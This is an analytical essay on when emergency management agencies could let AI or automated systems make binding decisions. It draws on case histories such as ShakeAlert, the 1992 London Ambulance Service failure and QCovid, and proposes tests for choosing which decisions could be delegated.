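# Evidence standards for letting an AI make binding decisions in emergency management

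## What it means for an AI's recommendation to become binding

Emergency management agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast floods, rank emergency calls, assess damage from satellite images and suggest where to send supplies and crews. In most of these uses, a person reads the output and decides what to do. A recommendation becomes binding when it takes effect without a person's approval, whether or not the rules let someone stop it.

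Suppose two calls reach a control room within the same minute and only one ambulance is free. A man of sixty has chest pain, and a woman of eighty has fallen and cannot get up. Software transcribes both calls and ranks the chest pain first. In one control room, the ranking appears on a nurse's screen, and no ambulance moves until she sends it. In another, the software sends the ambulance to the man, and the nurse has twenty seconds to cancel the order. In a third, the software sends the ambulance without involving the nurse, though she may read about it later in the log. The ranking could be identical in all three, but if the nurse does nothing, the ambulance stays where it is in the first control room and leaves in the other two.

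An AI is an advisor if its output has no effect until a person with authority adopts it. It has decision authority if others must carry out its choices without further approval, as when an ambulance crew must drive where the software sends them. Promotion is the formal step by which an agency gives decision authority to an AI that was an advisor. It applies to a named decision, such as which waiting call gets the next free ambulance, and not to the software as a whole. The same program could have authority over that choice and remain an advisor on whether to divert an ambulance already on its way to another call.

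### Three control arrangements

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid evidence review that a consortium of European science academies prepared for the European Commission, sets out three arrangements for crisis work under their usual names. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person approves each decision. In a human-on-the-loop system, the AI decides while a person supervises. In a human-out-of-the-loop system, no person takes part in routine operation, though people usually keep the power to switch the system off.

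Each arrangement depends on a different human skill. Approval calls for a judgement on every recommendation. Supervision calls for vigilance, since the nurse has to notice the one dispatch she should cancel among the many she should leave alone, and she has to notice it in time. With no person in routine operation, the burden moves to the managers who decided beforehand where the system may run. (The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which on SAPEA's reading rules this arrangement out for such uses.)

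Supervision also requires limits on when the AI may decide. SAPEA describes the AI as acting within an "operating decision domain". A simpler term is operating limits, meaning the written conditions of hazard, place, data and load that must hold. For example, a control room might let software dispatch ambulances on an ordinary weekday but return the choice to the nurse when more than a set number of calls are waiting or a flood has closed roads that the software's map still shows as open.

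### Four stages of automation

Software can take over some parts of a dispatch while people keep the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four functions. In the dispatch, information acquisition means taking down the callers' words and finding their locations. Information analysis means estimating how much danger each caller is in. Decision and action selection means choosing who gets the ambulance, and action implementation means sending the order to the crew. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different functions to different levels.

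Promotion concerns the last two stages, choosing and acting. An agency that replaces typing with speech recognition has automated information gathering, and one that buys a cardiac risk score has automated some analysis, but the nurse still chooses in both cases. The choosing stage is less clear-cut because an advisor already does part of it. Software that names one caller for one ambulance has selected an action and lacks only the authority to put it into effect. An older ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank helps show where promotion begins. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person time to stop the action and otherwise goes ahead. Promotion is the move from the fifth level to the sixth or beyond.

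Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design primarily by how the automation affects human performance, with secondary criteria that include how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can create new work in coordinating with the machine. When software sends the ambulances, a nurse who used to make those choices now monitors them, which is a different job and possibly one she does worse. An agency that measures only the software's accuracy therefore misses part of what it is about to change.

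SAPEA objects that models of this family assume a single operator and a stable setting. In a disaster, many people and several machines act at once, and giving the machines more autonomy can lower performance because people lose track of the situation and coordination breaks down. This objection seems right. The four stages identify what an agency is handing over, but they do not predict how a busy operations room will function afterwards.

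### Triage, disaster logistics and incident command

Triage is the sorting of patients or calls by urgency when staff cannot serve all of them at once. After a train crash, paramedics may tag casualties red for immediate treatment, yellow for those who can wait, green for minor injuries, and black for those who are dead or whom they cannot save with the means at hand. Control rooms sort calls by priority code, and much of their evidence is what a frightened caller manages to say. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, so the patient waits too long. Over-triage rates a case as more urgent than it is, which can send an ambulance to someone with a sprained ankle when another patient needs it. With a fixed number of ambulances, a rule that reduces one error will often increase the other, so a rule can have a good overall accuracy score even if the errors it adds do more harm than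 the ones it prevents.

Disaster logistics is the movement of supplies, equipment and crews to where people need them. SAPEA lists uses for AI in this work, including planning shelters and stockpiles, positioning goods before a disaster, siting distribution centres and field hospitals, and directing relief as events unfold. Agencies often have hours to make these decisions, rather than the seconds available for a dispatch, and can reverse some of them, for example by turning a lorry round. But it is harder to tell whether these decisions were right. SAPEA notes that a satellite image may show how far a flood extends but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water, so an agency may never know for certain whether it sent water to the right town.

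An allocation can also commit another department's money. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports one US official's account of a jurisdiction with no shared emergency fund, where departments cover the cost of whatever they deploy, which leads to a good deal of negotiation during an incident. A binding recommendation there would decide who pays as well as what is needed.

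In the United States, the people who make such choices during an incident work within the Incident Command System (ICS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes as a standardized way to manage any hazard on the scene. An incident commander is in charge, or a unified command when several agencies share responsibility. Each section below command has a chief. Operations directs the work on the ground, planning collects information and prepares the action plan, logistics provides people and material, and finance and administration tracks costs. Some incidents also have a section for intelligence and investigations. Away from the scene, emergency operations centres support the commander with coordination and resources, while multiagency coordination groups set policy and allocate scarce resources.

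Within this structure, an agency can hand an AI only the decisions that the agency itself holds. The logistics section may decide where to put a supply depot. A multiagency group may decide which of two counties gets the last helicopter, and neither county could give an AI the authority to settle that on its own. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) lists command advisors separately from the command staff and the general staff, so an AI that advises has a human counterpart in existing doctrine. An AI that directs others fits less easily, because ICS delegates authority to people who have qualified for a position.

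### Advice that binds in practice

The rules can give a nurse formal authority over every dispatch while the software in effect makes the decisions. To use that authority, she needs time, knowledge and some protection if she rejects the software's advice and turns out to be wrong.

Time is the easiest to check because it only takes arithmetic. A nurse who must clear 120 recommendations an hour has thirty seconds for each. If reviewing a call properly takes two minutes, she can review at most 30 in the hour, and only if she approves the other 90 instantly, without reviewing them.

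According to the literature on meaningful human control that SAPEA draws on, a person's approval keeps a decision under human control only to the extent that the person can understand or question the advice. A bare ranking, drawn from data the nurse cannot see, gives her little to question. Emergency managers told Greenberg and Anderson they worry that staff, especially less experienced ones, will miss errors in the output of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and act on them. This worry is not a measured result, but it is plausible because staff in many offices have no colleague to ask. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

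Protection for staff who override the system gets less attention. Suppose the nurse overrides the ranking and sends the ambulance to the woman who fell, and the man with chest pain dies. She will have to explain why she departed from the system. If she had followed it and the woman had died, she could have said that she followed the system. Unless the agency stands behind staff who refuse advice in good faith, it is safer for the nurse to agree, whether or not that is safer for the patients. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of an alert against other evidence, also makes staff more likely to agree, even when nobody fears for a job.

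If nurses accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the software may be nearly always right or the nurses may have stopped checking, so the refusal rate alone does not show whether the advice has become binding. An AI can also have less authority in practice than the rules give it. If a supervisor rechecks each of its orders before the crew moves, it is closer to an advisor.

An agency can make an AI's recommendations binding without deciding to, by adding calls to the queue or cutting the staff who used to check the AI's advice. A sound standard would treat advice that staff cannot realistically refuse as binding, and would require the same evidence for it as for formally binding decisions. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid the standard would be to keep a nurse at the desk to review the advice but give her no time to do it.

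### Where emergency management stands in 2026

Most AI products on sale to emergency managers supply input, such as a risk score, a forecast or a draft, to a process that people run, and are not marketed as making decisions. In terms of the four stages, they gather and analyse information. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND, found 1,179 products from 717 companies in the US market, using data from October 2025 to March 2026. Some 53 percent serve disaster response, 36 percent recovery and 12 percent preparedness. About half are purpose-built for emergency management or have documented use in it, and more than 40 percent are general-purpose software not designed for it.

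A buyer who wanted to promote one of these products to binding use would find little outside assurance about it. Jensen and colleagues checked whether companies publicly claimed to follow either of two governance standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify compliance with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no certification, so no third party can verify a company's claim to follow it. Companies made either claim for fewer than 1 percent of the products. The researchers caution that a missing public claim does not prove poor governance. The limits of certification matter more for promotion, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's practices, and a company could be certified even if its software ranked emergency calls badly.

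Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented deployment across multiple sites or countries, but Jensen and colleagues, who did not observe the products in use, warn that deployment is not evidence of performance. They also found that most of the products stop working when connectivity fails, as it often does in disasters. Losing an AI that only advises is a nuisance, but if the AI has decision authority, staff must be able to take the decision back immediately, even at the worst point of the incident.

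Actual use is even more modest. Greenberg and Anderson, who drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations, report that sophisticated AI is not widespread among emergency managers. The most common example was using a language model for research, notes, translation or planning, sometimes through a personal account the employer had not approved. One city's public safety agencies were building dispatch software to automate notifications, with a human approving them. The participants came to events held by an initiative that promotes AI in the field, so they probably know more about it than their peers, yet almost all the AI they described only gave advice.

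Research has not settled how much control people should keep. Much work exists on control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but for crisis management, SAPEA reported in December 2025 that there appears to be no evidence yet on adequate levels of control for different applications. Its working group had less than six months and made a targeted search, so it may have missed something. Still, the Commission's emergency coordination centre had asked for the review, and a body of directly relevant trials would have been hard to overlook.

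This gap also applies to leaving a person in the loop, since nobody has shown that a nurse's approval, under disaster load, catches the errors it is meant to catch. The gap is therefore no reason to prefer that arrangement. SAPEA advises against giving AI decisions that involve moral trade-offs, on the grounds that such values are hard to formalise and that AI cannot take part in democratic deliberation. Those are serious arguments, and they do not depend on what a trial of the three arrangements would find.

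A standard for promotion written now is therefore partly a proposal. Law and incident command doctrine fix some of its terms, and agencies can borrow evidence from trials and from automated systems already in use. Other terms, such as how many cases an agency should collect or how many seconds the nurse should have to cancel an order, are matters of judgement. An agency that writes such a number into its rules should record that it chose the number and why.

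## Automated systems that already decide in emergencies

Most AI in emergency management only advises, but some automated systems already act without case-by-case approval. They brake trains when an earthquake starts and release relief money when a river forecast exceeds a set threshold. In London in 1992, one such system largely decided which ambulance went where. Most follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance, and none of the six described here uses the kind of machine learning found in current AI products. England's QCovid model comes closest, because its weights came from patient data. The record is still useful because much of the trouble came from bad input data and from staff who could not correct it, and a system that learns from data would face the same problems.

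### Earthquake warnings that move machinery

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, called P waves, ahead of the slower waves that do most of the damage. An early warning system detects the P waves and sends an alert before the slower waves arrive. The alert usually comes only seconds ahead of them, so nobody has time to review it first.

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, sends warnings to phones and to organisations that have connected machinery to it. A transit operator can set its trains to slow down, and a fire station can set its doors to open before the shaking jams them. The organisations choose these responses when they connect the equipment, before any alert arrives. USGS and its university partners sent alerts to selected test users for several years before they began warning the public in California in 2019.

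ShakeAlert works mainly by fixed seismological rules. One requires readings from at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart, before an alert can go out, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). This rule did not prevent a false alert on 4 December 2025, when ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. In a preliminary analysis, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), USGS traced the error to five seismometers near the California border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

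The agreement of five stations was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because three of them had the same communications problem. The alert therefore resulted from three separate faults, not five. Requiring a minimum number of stations to agree protects against independent faults, but much less against faults that affect several stations at once. Other safeguards in the software were also insufficient. USGS cannot simply wait for more stations to report, because waiting uses up the seconds of warning that make an alert useful.

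Staff on watch around the clock checked the data and withdrew the alert, but only after it had reached people's phones. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the first wholly false alert, though earlier ones had gone to more people than they should have. The system also underestimated the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California in 2019, putting it at about 6.3. Underestimates can leave people without a warning they should have had.

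Italy has connected a similar system to the high-speed trains between Rome and Naples. It began operating on 3 May 2025, according to Euronews' *Rome–Naples railway line gets earthquake early warning system that stops trains automatically* (2025). *The first Earthquake Early Warning System for the high-speed railway in Italy* (2026), by the system's developers Colombelli, Zollo and colleagues, sets out a series of empirical equations and thresholds. That is simpler than the label "AI-driven" suggests, which a machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Seismic Early Warning System Protects Rome-Naples High-Speed Rail* (2025) gives the system.

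Twenty stations stand along about 200 km of track. When one of them records a sudden signal, a filter checks whether a passing train caused it, as happens hundreds of times a day. If the signal looks like an earthquake, the software measures the first seconds of the P wave and predicts the peak ground acceleration, the strongest shaking expected at that spot. It then compares the prediction with a threshold. In the version the developers ran on live data, the threshold was 10 percent of gravitational acceleration at one station and 5 percent at its neighbours.

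Once the alert is out, the signalling system can brake trains in or near the affected stretch without waiting for the driver. The software cannot withdraw an alert while the shaking lasts, and normal service resumes only after staff have inspected the line. A train at full speed may need longer to stop than the warning allows, so much of the benefit comes from keeping other trains out of that stretch.

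Strong earthquakes are rare near this line, so the developers replayed recordings of 56 earthquakes, with magnitudes from 3.5 to 6.5, from two other rows of sensors in central Italy. They added the vibration of passing trains to the signals and tried 22 combinations of settings. The first alert typically came within 3 to 10 seconds of the first detection.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 90 percent, but the rate depends heavily on which earthquakes are included. Across all 56 earthquakes, the prediction at the first alert was right at 85 to 97 percent of stations, depending on the settings. Many of these were correct predictions of only weak shaking. For earthquakes strong enough to cross the threshold somewhere along the railway line, the range was 65 to 85 percent, rising to between 80 and 93 percent five seconds later. A railway deciding whether to let the system control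 the brakes needs the figures for strong earthquakes, since it is buying the system for those.

The developers also ran the software on live data from March 2020 to January 2022. Nine earthquakes occurred near the line in that time, none above magnitude 3.4, and none set off an alert. That was useful evidence that small tremors would not stop the trains, but the trial included no earthquake that should have stopped them. Railway Supply's *Italy implements earthquake early warning system on high-speed rail* reports that after the system went into operation, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake stopped trains automatically. This shows that the connection from sensor to brake works, but one event cannot show how often the system will stop trains needlessly.

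The railway had a reasonable case for going ahead on this evidence. No controller could judge an earthquake and brake the trains in the same few seconds, so the alternative was to do nothing until the shaking arrived. A needless stop also does limited harm, because the railway can inspect the track and start the trains again.

### Relief money released by a forecast

A river forecast can give a week's notice or more, which is enough time to hand out cash before the water arrives if the money is ready. National societies in the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies can agree on the spending through an early action protocol, which sets out the hazard, the forecast threshold, the actions and their cost. The federation reviews the protocol before a flood is forecast. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the federation releases money from its emergency fund without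 a new appeal. The threshold is a fixed rule, and the forecast usually comes from a physical model of the weather or the river.

To win approval, a society has to present evidence of how often the forecast would have caught past hazards, and how often it would have raised a false alarm, with as much notice as the actions require. This evidence is often limited because the money is for uncommon events. Thirty years of records would contain about six floods of a size that occurs once in five years. A forecast that caught five of them has a hit rate of 83 percent, and one more miss would lower it to 67 percent.

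Some protocols include a stop mechanism, which lets staff halt the remaining work if later forecasts improve, but staff cannot recover cash that families have already received. Red Cross staff call this "acting in vain" and accept in advance that it will sometimes happen.

The United Nations has used the same approach in Bangladesh. In July 2020, its Central Emergency Response Fund released about $5.2 million ahead of flooding on the Jamuna river. Agencies went on standby when the forecast for about ten days ahead crossed one threshold, and began distributing aid when the forecast for about five days ahead crossed another. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople et al., 2021) found that households that received cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. The fund paid out again before the Jamuna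 flooded in July 2024.

The 2020 result is good evidence for paying early when a flood does come, but it does not show that the thresholds were set correctly. To judge that, an agency would also have to count the times a forecast triggered payments and no flood followed, and the floods for which no money went out.

### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service carried more than 5,000 patients a day and had until recently run its control room on paper. Staff wrote each call on a form, a conveyor belt took the forms to a collection point, and an allocator who knew where the ambulances were chose which one to send. Managers wanted a computer to do most of this. Their new software followed fixed rules and proposed the nearest ambulance that its records showed as available. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could accept the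 proposal and send the ambulance. An allocator had to choose only when no ambulance was that close.

The computer's proposals became binding in practice, even though a person still accepted each one. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) records that from 26 October the control room used only the computer's allocations, and that staff found it extremely difficult to intervene and correct them.

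Managers had plenty of evidence before the launch, most of it discouraging. They had been introducing parts of the system across London's three divisions since January. In those months the software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and an error in a formula made it overlook every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Nobody had tested the complete system under a full load. An internal review in March recommended a full-load test of the communications network, but the project's managers did not act on it and the service's board never received the review. On launch day, 81 of 1,513 reported problems were still open. The service had graded two of them as severe enough to stop the system from working properly in live operation, and another 44 as problems that would mean poorer service to patients.

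Until 26 October, staff had kept printed copies of the calls, and an allocator in each division could override the computer. That day, managers took away the paper, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators and began running all of London as one area. The system started at seven in the morning with few calls, and staff coped. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more ambulances. It sent two to the same patient, or sent a distant ambulance when a nearer one was available. Each mismatch between the computer's records and the real fleet produced an error message, and the growing queue of messages slowed the computer. Patients still waiting rang again, which increased the number of calls. At the worst point, callers waited about ten minutes for anyone to answer.

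The inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients on the two days than on an average October day, and that calls were only 6 percent above average once it had adjusted for repeat calls, although managers had suggested that the days were unusually busy. It concluded that the computer had not broken down in a technical sense and had, overall, done what its designers intended. The design needed nearly perfect information about every ambulance, which London's radio network and hurried crews could not supply.

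Accounts of the failure often include a death toll. *Safety failure*, an essay on the University of Cambridge's computing site, repeats a belief that about 20 people died as a result. The delays were severe, but that figure is not established. The inquiry team asked news organisations to make clear that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

The service went back to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. In the early hours of 4 November, the computer broke down because a programmer had left in some code that gradually used up the server's memory. The backup server failed to take over, and South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found no record of anyone having tested it. Staff listened to the tapes of recent calls to make sure they had missed none and went back to paper. Little harm followed, partly because the night was quiet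 and partly because staff had already been choosing ambulances themselves and could carry on. The system had done far more damage in October, while it was still running.

For any future system, the inquiry team recommended a return in steps, and it put dispatch by call takers on the computer's proposals last.

### Two pandemic allocation formulas

During the Covid-19 pandemic, England kept a Shielded Patient List of people advised to stay at home because the disease was especially dangerous to them. In February 2021, NHS Digital ran a model called QCovid on patients' records and added everyone above a risk threshold directly to the list. NHS England's letter to doctors, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), said this was done to act as quickly as possible and that doctors could remove patients afterwards. The Office for National Statistics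 puts the number added at 1.5 million. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* puts it at 1.7 million and reports that family doctors were asked to prioritise 820,000 of them for vaccination.

QCovid is a statistical model that University of Oxford researchers fitted to patient records. The weights for age, illnesses and other factors came from the data, but England's chief medical officer and senior clinicians set the two risk thresholds, according to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*. One was a 0.5 percent risk of catching Covid-19 and dying of it. The other was ten times the risk of a person of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

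Doctors could also use QCovid to discuss risk with individual patients. *QCovid algorithm*, the official record of that tool from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, describes it as an aid that does not make automated decisions by itself. The same model was therefore advisory in a doctor's surgery but binding when NHS Digital used it to extend the list.

The model had been independently tested when NHS England made that change. *An external validation of the QCovid risk prediction algorithm* (Nafilyan, Humberstone and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the records of 34.9 million adults in England. The results were strong for a model that ranks a whole population. When two people of the same sex were compared, the one who died of Covid-19 sooner also had the higher predicted risk in about 94 percent of pairs in the first wave of the pandemic. The 5 percent of people with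 the highest predicted risk included 66 percent of the men and 72 percent of the women who died of Covid-19.

The overall results fit the actual decision less closely, because about 84 percent of the first-wave deaths in the test were among people aged 70 or over, who should already have been offered a vaccine by February 2021. Extending the list made the most difference to younger people, so the study's results by five-year age band are a better guide than the overall figure.

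The test also handled missing data differently, so the model it evaluated was not exactly the model used to extend the list. Body mass index was missing for 44 percent of the people in the test, and Nafilyan and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates based on each person's other characteristics. NHS Digital instead gave everyone with a missing value an index of 31, which counts as obese, because it preferred listing people unnecessarily to leaving out someone at high risk.

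About 430,000 patients had at least one such default value in their assessment, according to Pulse. Another error came from the records of women who had once had gestational diabetes, a condition of pregnancy that often goes away after the birth. NHS Digital acknowledged, Pulse reported, that the tool had sometimes treated this as ordinary diabetes and that healthy women had wrongly been advised to shield. These women could ask their doctors to take them off the list. This safeguard worked, but it moved the checking to family doctors, one of whom told Pulse that redoing part of it had taken many hours and still left patients with questions.

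A QCovid error usually caused someone unnecessary worry and got them vaccinated earlier. This did that person little harm, but while vaccines were scarce, each person who moved up the queue pushed someone else back.

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to choose the first 5,000 staff for Covid-19 vaccination. The formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of its Covid-19 patients. It used no machine learning. People had written its rules, as PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* points out, so the fault lay in those rules.

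Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents said they had heard two explanations: they were young, and they had no assigned location to enter into the calculation. Residents move between departments, so a blank location could describe a doctor who worked in several high-risk wards. The blank counted against them at Stanford, whereas in England a blank raised a patient's priority. Neither choice is right for every decision, but someone has to make it deliberately, because a program will handle an empty field in some way even if nobody has considered how.

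A manager could have caught this mistake without data on who later fell ill, by counting the 5,000 names on the list by job and seeing that residents were almost absent. The chief residents complained in writing on 17 December, and their colleagues protested at the hospital the next morning. A director told the protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford apologised the same day. Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

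### Why some held up and others failed

| System | Method | What took effect | Evidence beforehand | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShakeAlert | Mainly fixed rules | Phone warnings, slower trains, open fire station doors | Several years of alerts to test users | Nobody before the alert; staff could withdraw it afterwards | In use, with one wholly false alert in December 2025 |
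| Rome–Naples railway | Equations and fixed thresholds | Braking of trains | Replays of 56 earthquakes; a live run without a strong one | Nobody during the shaking; staff reopen the line | One reported automatic stop |
| Forecast-triggered funds | Fixed threshold on a forecast | Release of relief money | Past hits and false alarms | Staff, where the protocol has a stop mechanism | Less hunger among households paid before the 2020 Bangladesh flood |
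| London Ambulance Service | Fixed rules | Choice of ambulance | Partial trials that had exposed serious faults | Staff in principle, but with great difficulty | Severe delays; partly manual working resumed the next day |
| QCovid | Statistical model fitted to patient data | Addition to the shielding list | Independent test on 34.9 million adults | Doctors, after the addition | About 1.5 million added, some of them wrongly |
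| Stanford vaccine formula | Fixed rules | Choice of the first 5,000 staff | No reported test | Managers | Seven of more than 1,300 residents chosen; formula replaced within a week |

The amount of testing does not fully explain which systems worked well. QCovid had by far the largest test and still put healthy women on the list, while the Italian railway's system had never responded to a strong earthquake on its own line. London's managers acted against the evidence they had.

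A train stopped by a false earthquake alarm can start again, and the stop does not make the next earthquake harder to detect. In London's ambulance dispatch system, however, each wrong allocation left the computer with less accurate information about the fleet, which made the next allocation more likely to be wrong. Testing one call at a time would have missed this problem, because it grew with the number of calls in progress. When decisions draw on the same ambulances or supplies, an agency needs to test the whole system at full load and with faulty data.

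It also matters whether people can correct the result while correction is still useful, which is different from having someone approve each decision. Nobody can veto an earthquake alert in three seconds, and the railway manages without a veto because it decided beforehand to accept needless stops. QCovid's errors could wait for a doctor to review them. A patient who needs an ambulance cannot wait for a review, and London's managers had removed the paper records and working arrangements that let staff catch mistakes as they happened.

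## Choosing which decisions could be handed over

An agency should begin by naming one decision and asking whether any evidence could justify handing it over to an AI. If none could, a trial would waste money and might make the system look more trustworthy than it is. The decision must be defined narrowly enough to fix the options and the moment of choice. "Dispatch" is too broad because it covers dozens of choices, but "which idle ambulance moves to which standby point when a district has none free" is specific enough.

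Any set of tests for choosing which decisions to hand over is a proposal, but five considerations seem to matter most: whether anyone can find out afterwards if the decision was right, how often it arises, whether staff can reverse it, whether waiting for a person to make it would lead to deaths, and whether it sets one group's interests against another's.

### Five tests and the reason for each

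An agency can judge an AI's record only if it can later find out which decisions were right. It can check an earthquake alert within a minute or two, because the ground either shakes or doesn't. Errors in some other decisions can go undetected. If an AI wrongly gives a black tag to a casualty who could have lived, marking him as beyond saving, he dies untreated and his death makes the tag look correct.

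Decisions that are made often supply more cases for judging an AI. A control room that moves idle ambulances fifty times a day produces about 1,500 cases a month, while a county that orders an evacuation every three years produces about three a decade. SAPEA concluded that AI does best on the standardised, data-heavy tasks typical of frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. Recordings of past events can partly make up for rarity, as they did for the Italian railway's earthquake system.

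If the AI's decisions can be reversed, its mistakes will do less harm while the agency is still learning how often it makes them. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a research review, argues that people must keep final authority in high-stakes settings because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible consequences. This is too strict as a blanket rule, because doing nothing can be irreversible too. Staff can close a fire station door that the AI opened needlessly, but they may be unable to open one that it left shut and an earthquake then jammed. The agency should ask which error it could correct, a needless action or a failure to act.

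Handing over a decision must also bring some benefit. If a person can approve each choice without harmful delay, the agency may as well keep the approval step. The delay can be hard to see because it builds up across a queue. A nurse who spends thirty seconds on each of forty waiting calls needs twenty minutes to get through them all.

The last test is whether a decision sets one group's interests against another's. Evidence can show that moving an ambulance from a village to a town would get help to the town's patients two minutes sooner and to the village's patients ten minutes later, but not whether that exchange is fair. Whoever configures the software still makes that judgment, perhaps without realizing it.

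*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the unsafe default behaviour of one deployed emergency triage tool came from the lack of any instruction on how to weigh under-triage against over-triage. In the same study, the language model GPT-5-mini conserved resources but put patients in danger, referring only 8 percent of non-emergency cases for emergency care but identifying only 42 percent of emergencies. Plain-language instructions about priorities changed the behaviour of the more capable models.

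How an agency weighs missed emergencies against needless ambulances strongly affects when software should send one. Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a caller has an emergency, and the agency considers a missed emergency *k* times as bad as a needless ambulance. The software should send an ambulance when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors count equally and 10 percent if a missed emergency is nine times as bad. An analyst can calculate the threshold, but officials who answer to the public should choose *k*, because that is a policy decision.

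### Seven decisions compared

The table applies the tests to seven decisions. The entries are judgements about a typical agency, and local conditions could change them.

| Decision | Can staff know afterwards? | How often? | Can staff reverse it? | Does waiting cost lives? | Does it set groups against each other? | Could evidence justify handing it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fire station doors on an earthquake alert | Yes, within minutes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, within seconds | No | Yes |
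| Moving idle ambulances | Mostly, from later response times | Many times a day | Yes, unless a call comes first | Sometimes, through accumulated delay | Yes, between districts | Yes, once managers set minimum cover for each district |
| Ranking low-priority calls | Partly, from hospital records | Many times a day | Yes, while the caller waits | Sometimes, when the queue is long | Sometimes | Yes, within limits and with set weights for errors |
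| Pre-positioning supplies | Partly, because unmet need often goes unrecorded | A few times a season | Usually, until roads close | Rarely | Yes, between communities | Only for routine parts, such as restocking |
| Tagging mass-casualty patients | Partly, and poorly for black tags | Rarely | The tag, but not the lost treatment time | Yes | Yes | Only for parts, and never for black tags |
| Issuing public warnings | Usually, for whether the hazard arrived | Depends on the hazard | Only by correction, after people have acted | For sudden hazards | Sometimes | For sudden hazards, with wording agreed beforehand |
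| Ordering an evacuation | Partly, because nobody sees what staying would have done | Rarely | Poorly | Sometimes | Yes | No |

An agency should not add up the answers as scores. A larger trial will not help if nobody can tell good choices from bad ones, and greater accuracy will not settle a dispute about fairness. The other three answers mainly affect how much evidence an agency needs and whether the gain is worth the trouble. Opening fire station doors is a good candidate even though strong earthquakes are rare, because a needless opening does little harm. For an AI that learns from data, moving idle ambulances is a better candidate because new cases occur every day.

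Whether an AI should issue public warnings by itself needs to be decided separately for each hazard. An earthquake leaves no time for review, but a hurricane usually leaves time for a meteorologist to check what an agency is about to publish. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that a county emergency manager published an AI-generated graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds to the Alabama coast. The graphic served the manager's purpose of getting people to take the local risk seriously, but it was meteorologically wrong. Bittle also reports that most emergency managers are not very good at sending alerts quickly or in plain language. That is a good reason to use AI for drafting, but a much weaker reason to let it publish hurricane warnings by itself.

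Part of a decision may meet the evidence standard even if the whole decision does not. At a train crash, software could send a paramedic back to any green-tagged patient whose breathing gets worse, while a clinician still decides who gets a black tag. Before a storm, it could restock depots to levels that officials have already set. It could also put evacuation buses on standby when a forecast crosses a threshold, much as relief funds already release money based on forecasts. An elected official would still decide whether to order the evacuation.

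### Moral trade-offs and unprecedented crises

SAPEA argues against giving AI moral trade-offs partly because values are hard to express in a form software can use. It also questions whether AI has any mandate to make decisions that weigh people's rights and interests against each other, as decisions in pandemics and droughts often do. Relying on language models for hard choices may also leave people less able to make them, which SAPEA calls "moral deskilling". The argument about mandate is the strongest of these because better software would not answer it. Residents can question a mayor who orders them out of their homes and vote the mayor out, but they can't hold software to account in the same way.

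SAPEA points out that no training data exist for unprecedented crises and that many extreme weather models assume the future will resemble the past. It acknowledges progress in applying learned patterns to unfamiliar weather, but it considers AI unable to redefine a problem when the first approach fails. That judgement dates from December 2025 and may not last. A more durable reason for caution is that even if an AI can reason well about a kind of event that has never happened, an agency has no track record to show it.

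In a novel event, the evidence that justified giving the AI authority no longer applies. That does not prove a person would choose better, because commanders have no record in such events either. Even routine decisions, such as moving idle ambulances, can be affected when something like a chemical leak closes half the city. Someone other than the AI should be able to declare that such an event has put the AI outside its operating limits.

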